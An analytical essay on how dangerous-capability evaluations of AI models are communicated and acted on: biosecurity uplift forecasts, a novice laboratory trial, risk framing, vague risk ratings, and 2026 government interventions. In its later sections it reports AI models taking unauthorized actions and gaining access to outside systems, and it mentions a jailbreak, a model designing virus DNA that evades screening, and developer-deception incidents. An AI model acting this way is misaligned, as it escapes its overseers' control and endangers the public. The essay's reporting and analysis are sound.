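These estimates are of the risk to the whole world, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that model adds. If three rivals already sell models as good as the virologists, a fourth probably adds much less than 1.2 percentage points. The experts may also have raised their estimates partly because an AI that matches top virologists by 2026 is probably more capable in other ways too.

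Events in 2028 can't show whether 0.3% was a good estimate, but researchers have checked a related forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the trial with 153 novices. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus in cells.

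| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, but there were so few of them that this could be chance. The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The 1.5% estimate depends on a connection between test performance and help in the laboratory, and that connection now looks weaker than the experts probably assumed.

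The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The median of 0.3% doesn't show this spread. An executive who would act on a risk of 0.1% or more could get opposite advice from two reasonable experts.

After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also became more similar, but this may be partly due to conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results.

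Such estimates are probably more useful for interpreting possible results than for measuring the risk. Parry and colleagues asked what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Before paying for a trial, a company could ask its own advisers the same question and find out whether even a fivefold improvement in novices' success would change its executives' decisions.

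### Scores without a plan

Product teams often have trouble acting on their own evaluations. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, such as a tool for writing up medical consultations. Seventeen had struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers named the results-actionability gap.

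One interviewee asked what the team would do if the product scored 0.5 on a measure of whether its answers matched the customer's documents. The best reply was "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. The interviewee described this as "collecting data without a plan for what we're going to do with it".

van der Maden and colleagues found two main causes. Some results were too vague, as when a tester called a chatbot patronizing and the team could not tell whether to change its tone, its instructions or the length of its answers. Other results were precise, but a product had so many interacting parts that nobody knew which one had caused the low score. When problems came up late in development, some teams launched anyway and left the problems for later, which often meant never. The researchers recommend deciding at the start what to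 adjust if a test goes badly, keeping records of why outputs fail, and changing one thing at a time.

These teams were not testing for catastrophic risks, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the figure of 17 out of 19 may not be representative. Tracing a score to a faulty part also matters less for dangerous capabilities, because a company can restrict access to an ability without knowing how the model acquired it. But the lack of a plan is just as harmful. If a company has not agreed on what to do about a virology score of 58%, its executives are in the same position as the team with a score of 0.5.

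### How the wording can change a decision

Evaluators can describe one finding in several accurate ways. The experts' pandemic estimates amount to a fivefold increase in risk, an extra 1.2 percentage points, or a fall from 99.7% to 98.5% in the chance that 2028 passes without such an epidemic. A fivefold increase sounds alarming, while a fall to 98.5% sounds almost reassuring.

Medical experiments reviewed in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl et al., 2011) suggest that the choice of statistical format matters. People thought a treatment had a larger effect, and found the evidence more persuasive, when they read the relative reduction in risk rather than the absolute one.

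The wording of a risk estimate can affect professionals' decisions too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave clinicians a colleague's assessment of a psychiatric patient and asked whether they would discharge him. When the assessment described the risk as 20 out of every 100 similar patients committing a violent act, 41% of the clinicians refused, compared with 21% when it described the risk as a 20% chance. The first wording seems to have made people picture actual acts of violence. AI executives might react differently, but they too have to decide whether to release something that has a small probability of causing serious harm.

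Evaluators also have to choose between absolute risk, the total danger with the model in use, and marginal risk, the danger the model adds to a baseline of what people can already do. Marginal risk is usually more relevant to a single release, because executives can only affect what their own model adds. But small increases add up as the baseline moves, so a regulator responsible for the whole industry also needs to know the absolute risk.

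An alarming demonstration doesn't show how often a model can repeat the result. In one test, Mythos 5.1 designed DNA for a dangerous virus that could get past suppliers' screening. However, it met all five of the test's criteria for only one of ten viruses, and only once for that virus. Anthropic also doubts that the test measures whether the DNA would work. An executive told only about the success might delay the model for a poor reason.

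Base rates can understate risk. Catastrophic biological attacks have been very rare, but that record mostly comes from a time when novices had no help from AI. Scale Labs found that non-experts with AI outperformed trained experts on several biology benchmarks, so the past may be a poor guide. The safest approach is to give the demonstration and the base rate in the same paragraph, along with the number of attempts and the skill of the person who made them.

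### One result rewritten for an executive

Anthropic's results on known biological weapons are mostly scores. Mythos 5.1 got 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the mark of 0.80 on both. It got 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5. Below is a version for an executive deciding whether to put the model on general sale as Claude Fable 5.1:

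> The decision is whether to sell Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone with the biological safeguards we used for Claude Fable 5. Without safeguards, the model could probably give a science graduate significant help in making a known biological weapon. It scored 58% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, where expert virologists with internet access average 22% on questions in their own field. The model seems to add little to the danger from Claude Mythos 5, which scored 59%, and biologists who tried both rated the new model's help as equal or lower. We have not shown that a beginner could do the laboratory work. In a trial of mid-2025 models, which did not include this one, beginners with AI did no better than beginners with only the internet. Several of our results come from an earlier version without safeguards, so they indicate what someone might do after stealing the model or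 getting past its filters. An ordinary customer should be able to do much less. We would have considered weaker safeguards if the model had scored below 22% on the virology test, and we would have recommended a delay if outside testers had repeatedly got past the filters within a week.

The two conditions in the last paragraph are invented. Anthropic would have to choose its own before testing, since a condition written afterward can always fit the result. The other changes have these purposes:

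| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The decision comes first. | The executive can judge each result by whether it affects the choice. |
| The expert average appears next to the score. | On its own, 58% looks like a mediocre mark. |
| The two long tasks and the DNA test are gone. | The tasks support the same conclusion as the virology test, and Anthropic doubts the DNA test. |
| The comparison with Mythos 5 is now about added danger. | A difference of 0.01 means little to someone who does not know the test. |
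| The laboratory trial is included. | The virology test measures advice, and the executive might otherwise assume that beginners can follow it. |
| The version without safeguards is described as a situation. | "Helpful-only snapshot", Anthropic's term, means nothing to most executives. |

STREAM groups its criteria under six headings, and the half page meets only some of them:

| STREAM heading | Included in the half page | Left to the full report |
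|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The person, the weapon and a score that would have lowered concern | A sample question |
| Construction and grading | What the virology test covers | The number and type of questions, and how evaluators graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Whether the safeguards were on | The exact version for each score, the tools and the prompts |
| Performance | The average score | The number of runs and the statistical uncertainty |
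| Baseline | The experts' average and their internet access | How many experts took part, how evaluators recruited them and how long they had |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and what would have changed it | Forecasts, disagreements and the time allowed for review before release |

The half page would therefore score poorly as a standalone report. McCaslin and colleagues want all the evidence in a single document so that outsiders can check it, so the half page could serve as the first page of a system card but not replace one. STREAM also has gaps as a guide for executives, because it does not cover what the safeguards would cost or when the decision is due. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed.

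The check also shows that the half page leaves out the disagreement among the chemists. If the executive is also deciding about chemical safeguards, the half page should mention the 0 from one of the three experts, because it might mean that the model is weak in that expert's field or that the expert used it badly.

Many executives will read only the first page, so it matters who writes that page. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside a company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Evaluators could similarly protect an internal summary by writing it themselves and requiring that any edited version come back to them before it reaches the executive.

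## Reporting uncertainty so that a decision can use it

In early 1997, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River's spring flood would reach 49 feet at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the river from Grand Forks, North Dakota. The river rose to 54.35 feet, according to the agency's *Forecasting Methodology*. Most of the 60,000 people in the two towns had to leave their homes, and the National Weather Service (1998) put the damage along the US part of the river at about $4 billion. Many residents had taken 49 feet as a firm figure. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reported that the forecast had stood for weeks, and that people afterward spray-painted the number, with obscenities, on the remains of their houses.

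For their spring outlooks, the forecasters worked out two peaks, one assuming no more rain or snow and the other assuming an average amount. But other things besides the weather could raise the river. By the night of April 15, ice was holding the water 1.44 feet above the normal level for that flow, while the forecast crest was still 50 feet, according to a National Weather Service log. The next morning the Army Corps of Engineers alerted its crews to raise the emergency levee to 54 feet, four feet above the forecast and about four inches below the eventual crest.

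Forecasters then raised their figure by half a foot to a foot at a time and did not reach 54 feet until the evening of April 18. The National Weather Service concluded in its survey of the disaster that this "stair-stepping" had influenced decisions.

Past forecast errors could have provided a better range. The survey lists the spring outlooks for three towns on the river from 1980 to 1997 beside the peaks that followed, and a list like this shows how far outlooks usually miss. Even a range based on those misses might have been too narrow in 1997, because the National Weather Service blamed the error on an unprecedented combination of conditions.

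The political scientist Roger Pielke (1999), in *Who decides?*, concluded that forecasters must tell decision-makers how uncertain their forecasts are, because otherwise it is unclear who has decided how much risk to take. A town that hears only "49 feet" cannot weigh the chance of 54 feet against the cost of a higher levee, so the forecaster has in effect made that choice for it. *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a later review of the whole warning system, also found that the uncertainty was poorly communicated.

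### Whether people can use the odds

Stating the uncertainty in a forecast can help people make better decisions, even though some publish a single number for fear that a range will confuse people. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested this with simulated weather decisions. In one task, people decided whether to pay for salting the roads before a cold night or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. Those who saw the chance of freezing along with the forecast temperature made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature.

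Psychologists had earlier compared people's choices with a perfectly rational standard and found many mistakes. Joslyn and LeClerc compared the choices of people who had the odds with those of people who did not, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish the odds.

In these experiments, people trusted forecasts more when they came with odds, and a wrong forecast then reduced their trust less. Burgeno, in a dissertation supervised by Joslyn, ran four experiments in which people decided whether to close schools ahead of a snowstorm while the predicted snowfall changed. Revising the forecast reduced trust somewhat, but inaccuracy reduced it more. A forecaster who keeps an old number to look consistent will therefore probably lose more trust than they save.

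The volunteers in these experiments made imaginary decisions and gained nothing by misreading the odds, whereas an executive with a launch date might. AI evaluators also lack the track record that makes a weather forecaster's odds reliable. The experiments are good evidence that people can use a reliable probability, but they can't show how an executive would respond to an unreliable one.

### Four sources of doubt

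The doubt in a dangerous capability evaluation comes from at least four places, and only the first is easy to put in numbers.

| Source of doubt | Example | Can evaluators put it in numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks or participants | Only nine people in a trial finish the work. | Yes, with a standard statistical interval. |
| Incomplete elicitation | Testers give the model poor tools or too few attempts. | Partly, by trying harder and recording how much the score rises. |
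| Doubt that the task stands for the real harm | A model writes a good protocol that a novice cannot carry out. | Sometimes, by comparing several proxy results with more realistic ones. |
| Doubt about the threat itself | Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack. | Only as expert judgment. |

An interval around a test score usually covers only the first source of uncertainty, just as the two flood outlooks covered only rain and snow. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. The usual 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%, and with 1,000 tasks it would be much narrower. But if the testers forgot to give the model a code interpreter, the narrower interval would make readers more confident in the wrong number. A larger sample also would not have fixed the framing of the staff survey that METR criticized.

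Evaluators can still report the other three uncertainties, even if they can't measure them all. For elicitation, they can publish the score after one, ten and a hundred attempts. If the score is still rising at a hundred, the model's real ability is probably higher than the test found. For the proxy, they can list the steps of the real task that the test left out. For the threat, they can give the range of expert estimates, which was very wide in the pandemic forecasts.

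### Why "no significant difference" did not mean "no uplift"

The laboratory trial of 153 novices illustrates all four sources. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 77 people access to AI models and the internet, and 76 people access to the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

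Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of ratios that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. The 0.79 suggests that AI made novices slightly less likely to succeed, but the interval also includes large effects in either direction. If 6.6% of novices succeed with only the internet, the rate with AI could be from under 2% to about 17%.

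"No significant difference" means that a gap like this could easily arise by chance even if AI had no effect. Because so few people finished, the result would also be common if AI had a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Success was rarer than that, so by their calculation the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

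The other results lean toward a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% kept human cells growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. However, other versions of the model gave similar estimates.

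An executive could learn more from this estimate than from the word "significant". Suppose a company would strengthen its filters if AI at least doubled a novice's success on a typical task. A rough calculation from the published range, assuming a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, gives about a 13% chance that it does. The executive should then strengthen the filters if their threshold for acting is a 10% chance, but not if it is 20%. Without the estimate, they could have read the trial as showing "no effect" and left the filters alone in either case.

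The trial is better at ruling out very large effects. If AI had multiplied the odds by 4.7, as it did in the protocol-writing study, about 25% of the novices with AI should have finished, which is well outside the interval. So AI did not help as much in the laboratory as it did with writing protocols, at least for these people and these models.

### Applying the trial to newer models

The trial's statistical interval leaves out the other three kinds of doubt, including doubt about elicitation. The novices had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image to the models. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. But the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

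The trial was also easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. The success rates therefore probably overstate how many novices could do the whole job alone. It is harder to tell whether they overstate or understate the benefit from AI, since a model might also help someone find equipment and materials. Because the participants were paid volunteers in Boston, the trial is weak evidence about how many people would attempt an attack or how long they would persist.

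An executive deciding about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 had to extrapolate the result across more than a year of AI progress. The novices had started with models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and newer ones arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. The executive could reasonably conclude that models with high scores on written biology tests had not made laboratory work easy for beginners in 2025. The trial also identified practical obstacles to look for in 2026. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches manual techniques better.

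The executive could not conclude that Mythos 5.1 gave novices little help. The novices in the trial were held back partly because the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialized systems make far fewer such errors, so this obstacle may already be smaller. They also warn against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk". For a newer model, 1.42 is probably too low as a best guess, but the trial offers no way to calculate by how much.

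The result also doesn't show how much AI would help experts. A trained virologist can notice a bad suggestion and ask a better question, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why AI helps researchers more than it helped their novices. An executive worried about well-resourced teams would need a different study.

### What readers hear in "very likely"

Experts often use words to express uncertainty that is hard to quantify. The IPCC defines these words on a fixed scale, where "very likely" means a probability of more than 90%. Fordham University reports that most readers in research by David Budescu and colleagues took it to mean about 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of some 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted the phrases as the IPCC intended. People tended to read high probabilities as lower than intended and low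 ones as higher.

Printing the numbers beside the words greatly increased the share of correct readings, to 40%, but most readings were still wrong. The numbers helped most with the most extreme words. People's opinions about climate change also affected how they understood the phrases.

Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC pair each probability word with a default range and let authors narrow it when their data allow. "Likely" might normally mean 60–85%, but an author with good evidence could write "likely (65–75%)". Readers would then see both the category and how much the experts knew.

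Word choice also matters for small risks. The IPCC recommends describing them with negative terms such as "unlikely". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these terms communicate such risks less well than positive ones such as "a small probability". "A catastrophe is unlikely" draws attention to the catastrophe not happening, while "there is a small probability of a catastrophe" draws attention to the chance that it will.

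### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates its risks in words. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating. In April it again called the risk from misalignment "very low", but higher than for previous models. In August it changed the rating to "low".

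The rating did not closely follow the risk estimates. In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but the rating stayed at "very low". In August, the rating rose after the security incidents, although Anthropic still thought its old arguments probably held. Someone who followed only the headline rating would have missed the change in April and might have read too much into the one in August.

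Elsewhere in the August report, a rating stayed the same while the evidence behind it got weaker. Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was less confident because its tests no longer registered gains in capability. "Low" can therefore mean that good evidence points to a small risk, or that the evidence has become poor and nobody has seen a reason to change the rating. An executive needs to do nothing new in the first case but should ask for better tests in the second.

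Anthropic also revised its February rating of one weapons risk from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its biological safeguards had been off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for cybersecurity readers, called this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The revision suggests that errors in these ratings tend to understate risk. A company that overlooks a gap in its safeguards will rate the risk too low, and it is much harder to think of an oversight that would make it rate the risk too high.

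Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and would have leaned towards "medium" for misalignment risk. Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total risk cannot be "very low" if it includes that component.

Undefined probability words create more uncertainty when an argument combines them. Anthropic splits misalignment risk into separate claims, including that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if such misalignment exists. Combining these claims requires multiplying the chance of misalignment by the share of harm left after mitigation. If "very unlikely" means 1–10% and "somewhat likely" leaves 30–50% of the harm unmitigated, the expected harm is 0.3% to 5% of the possible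 harm, a 17-fold range. That range doesn't include uncertainty about how severe the possible harm is.

### What a change of rating could trigger

There is no public sign that the move to "low" changed a decision by itself. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly. On August 31 the company announced security and alignment work, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents the work as a response to the incidents. In one, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic would probably have done this work even if it had used a different word.

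Mowshowitz asked Anthropic for an if-then commitment on one of the specific dangers in the report, covering when stronger protections would be required and what they would be. A company could do the same for its ratings by attaching a range and an action to each word. The numbers below are invented, and they refer to the yearly chance that a company's misaligned models kill more than 1,000 people:

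| Rating | Yearly chance | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Below 1 in 100,000 | Reviews the risk again in the next regular report. |
| Low | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Has outsiders examine the weakest evidence within 60 days. |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Confines its newest model to closely monitored systems until the board has reviewed it. |
| High | Above 1 in 100 | Stops using the model until the estimate falls. |

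With this scale, a move from "very low" to "low" would trigger an outside examination with a deadline. The company could also show a rise within a category by adding a numerical range, as Budescu suggested for the IPCC, and writing "very low (1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000)". Anyone comparing the two reports could then have seen April's increase.

The categories in the table are wide because a number may look more scientific than the judgment behind it. If a company's experts disagree by more than the width of a category, the company can report a range, such as "low to medium", and say which action it will take.

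Even a poor numerical estimate makes disagreement easier to understand. When Anthropic writes "low" and Mowshowitz prefers "medium", readers can't tell whether they disagree about the danger or about the meaning of the words. If Anthropic wrote 1 in 5,000 and Mowshowitz answered 1 in 200, they could ask which part of the argument accounts for the 25-fold difference.

### What to write beside a result

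An evaluator can fit the useful information about uncertainty into a short note. The note should begin with a range that accounts for more than statistical error. If the range comes partly from judgment, the evaluator should state whose judgment it is, so that an executive does not mistake the range for a measurement.

The main source of doubt comes next. A list of a dozen limitations is accurate but almost useless, because the executive can't tell which one might reverse the conclusion. When the laboratory trial is used as evidence about a 2026 model, the age of the models it tested probably matters more than the small number of participants.

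The evaluator should then state in the note whether the result is more likely to be too high or too low, because being told only that the true figure could be either doesn't help an executive decide. Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is, and a test that supplies materials and equipment makes the complete task look easier than it is. If the errors are in opposite directions, the evaluator should say which is probably larger, or say that they don't know.

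The evaluator should also say what would narrow the range, and by when. A reliable answer about the novice trial's main result would require far more people, roughly 250 to 300 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, may be quicker because it uses information from the many people who never finish.

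Some checks can't narrow the range much. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it can't supply a measurement that the company never made.

Last, the note should specify who bears the burden of proof while the evidence is inconclusive, because that side usually loses. A company that must keep safeguards on until it shows they are unnecessary has a reason to pay for the next trial and finish it quickly. If safeguards can instead stay off until somebody else shows that the model is dangerous, the company benefits from continued uncertainty, and the people who need the evidence may lack both the money and the access to get it.

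This burden should have an end date. Without one, a precaution can stay in place long after anyone remembers the reason for it, and a temporary permission can become permanent. The executives can renew the arrangement when it expires, but they should have to sign a new decision that cites any new evidence.

Here is such a note for an imaginary model. All its numbers are invented:

> We think this model multiplies a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory tasks by between 0.9 and 4, and our best guess is 1.8. Six biologists estimated this range, starting from a trial of older models. We are least sure how much the newer model has improved at choosing materials. Our guess is more likely to be too low than too high, because nobody has tested the model with the laboratory software that customers can connect to it. A four-week test of choosing materials, with 120 beginners, would probably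 settle whether the improvement is large. The results can be ready by March 1. Until then the strict filters stay on, and the product team has to make the case for removing them. If the test is late, the chief executive will decide on March 15 whether to keep them.

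## What governments can do with an evaluation result

A chief executive who reads the note about the imaginary model can keep the strict filters on just because the range goes up to 4. A regulator will find it harder to order the company to keep them on. The company's lawyers will point out that the range starts at 0.9, so the model may not help beginners at all, and a judge may have to decide whether the rest of the evidence justifies the order.

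To act on an evaluation result, a regulator first needs a legal power that the result can trigger. When the White House issued an order on AI security in June 2026, the Office of Rep. Don Beyer complained that the order created ways to report risks but "fails to define procedures for responding to them once identified".

The law also has to set a standard of proof. On August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company acted on that possibility. A regulator required to show that the model had probably reached that level might have had to wait until September 1, two days before the release.

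A government's evidence also has to withstand a challenge. An executive can trust a colleague's half-page summary, but a regulator needs to know the exact version tested, the prompts and the number of attempts, so that another expert can repeat the evaluation. American courts can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency can't explain how the evidence led to it. If the courts also treat a model's output as protected speech, the government will probably have to justify any ban, and do so quickly.

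To act on an evaluation result, a regulator needs the evidence behind it, preferably before release. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic replied two weeks later without providing the logs. Casar (2026) wrote back that the company had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its models had acted outside their test environments in the past year. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behavior, but Casar replied that this "is an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. Anthropic had promised an independent review by METR. Casar himself could do little except set another deadline, because a single member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena.

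### Who gets the results, and what they can order

As of December 2026, governments differ far more in what they can order than in what they ask companies to report.

| Place | What companies report | Who receives it | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A report on each model's risks and evaluations, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The Commission can require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |
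| California | A safety framework, a report with each new model, regular summaries of the risk from internal use, and critical incidents within 15 days | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services for the last two | Nothing about the model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar documents, and incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nothing about the model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
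| United Kingdom | Whatever a company agrees to share | The AI Security Institute | Nothing |

The European deadlines and the model report come from the voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or with access to the source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million,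 whichever is higher.

This is the closest any of these governments comes to a written rule connecting a test result to an order. A concern is also easier to establish than a probability of harm, which suits the evidence evaluators can produce. But the powers are only four months old, and a company does not need the AI Office's approval before launching a model. The company normally has to send its report by the time the model goes on the market, so customers may already have the model when officials start reading the report.

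California's SB 53 works mostly by making companies publish what they know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. A company that publishes an alarming score and releases the model anyway may have complied fully. It breaks the law if it misleads the public about the risk or fails to follow its own framework.

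An alarming score does not count as an incident either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as a death or injury, though they also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It isn't clear that the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, since nobody was hurt. Singer and colleagues write that California will have to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

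New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach with a shorter deadline. Neither state can use a test result to keep a model off the market.

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to access a model, but its staff can test one thoroughly when a company cooperates. They can tell the company about a weakness privately before launch, which lets the company fix it without admitting to anything. This arrangement works less well when the institute and the company disagree. If a company gives the institute three working days, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, the institute can ask for more time but can't require it.

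### How Washington took two models off the market

The US government had no statute for blocking a dangerous model in June 2026, and it blocked two anyway.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber abilities and a threshold for calling it a "covered frontier model". Companies could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, according to the think tank IAPS. The order explicitly prohibits using it to create a licensing requirement.

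A week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the version of its Mythos 5 model for general use. The administration had tried and failed to persuade the company to hold back its latest models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both models came back on July 1, after 19 days.

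The Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Before the directive, Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any permit requirement without a plausible legal basis. The administration avoided that problem, at least for those 19 days, by using an existing power meant for another purpose.

### What part test results played

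Based on Transformer's reporting, a jailbreak rather than a test score seems to have triggered the withdrawal. Transformer reports that Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and describes the decision as made without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was.

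The dates support this, since the classified tests and threshold were not due until August 1, seven weeks after the directive. Officials may have run their own tests before then, but they were not applying the finished procedure the president had ordered.

Earlier evaluations probably mattered indirectly. Officials had been worried about this family of models since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the executive order to that announcement. A jailbreak of a weak model would have drawn little interest, but this one alarmed the government because evaluators had already shown what capabilities the safeguards were meant to block.

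One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That may have been a sensible reason for a delay, but Anthropic could not have met this condition by improving its safeguards or getting a better evaluation result.

The government may also have acted out of hostility to Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. A published finding, tied to a threshold that also applied to Anthropic's rivals, would have helped the government answer the suspicion that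 it was singling out Anthropic.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do, and officials asked it to start with a small release. On June 26 the company released the model only to a limited group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the federal government. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

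This is better evidence of a changed decision than most company announcements provide. Sam Altman wrote that day that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", so the earlier plan and the source of the request are on record. The evidence that an evaluation caused the change is much weaker. Officials had heard about the model's capabilities, but OpenAI did not attribute the request to a particular result. The Center for American Progress argues that the company was also responding to what had just happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, since a government request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's models off the market.

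The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders still could not answer in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies under it may share models with other governments. The last could determine how much the UK AI Security Institute gets to test. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two are not independent.

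The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about the framework, as Allen reported in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release any information about it, according to The Information.

The government has good reasons to keep some details of its evaluations secret. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models on them, and attackers might learn which systems the government was most worried about. But a company can't build safeguards in advance for a threshold it has never seen. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so developers know whether the government will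 review their model.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor that his family has invested in. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But if the standard and the results are both secret, a company that is treated worse than its rival can't show that the two models performed equally well.

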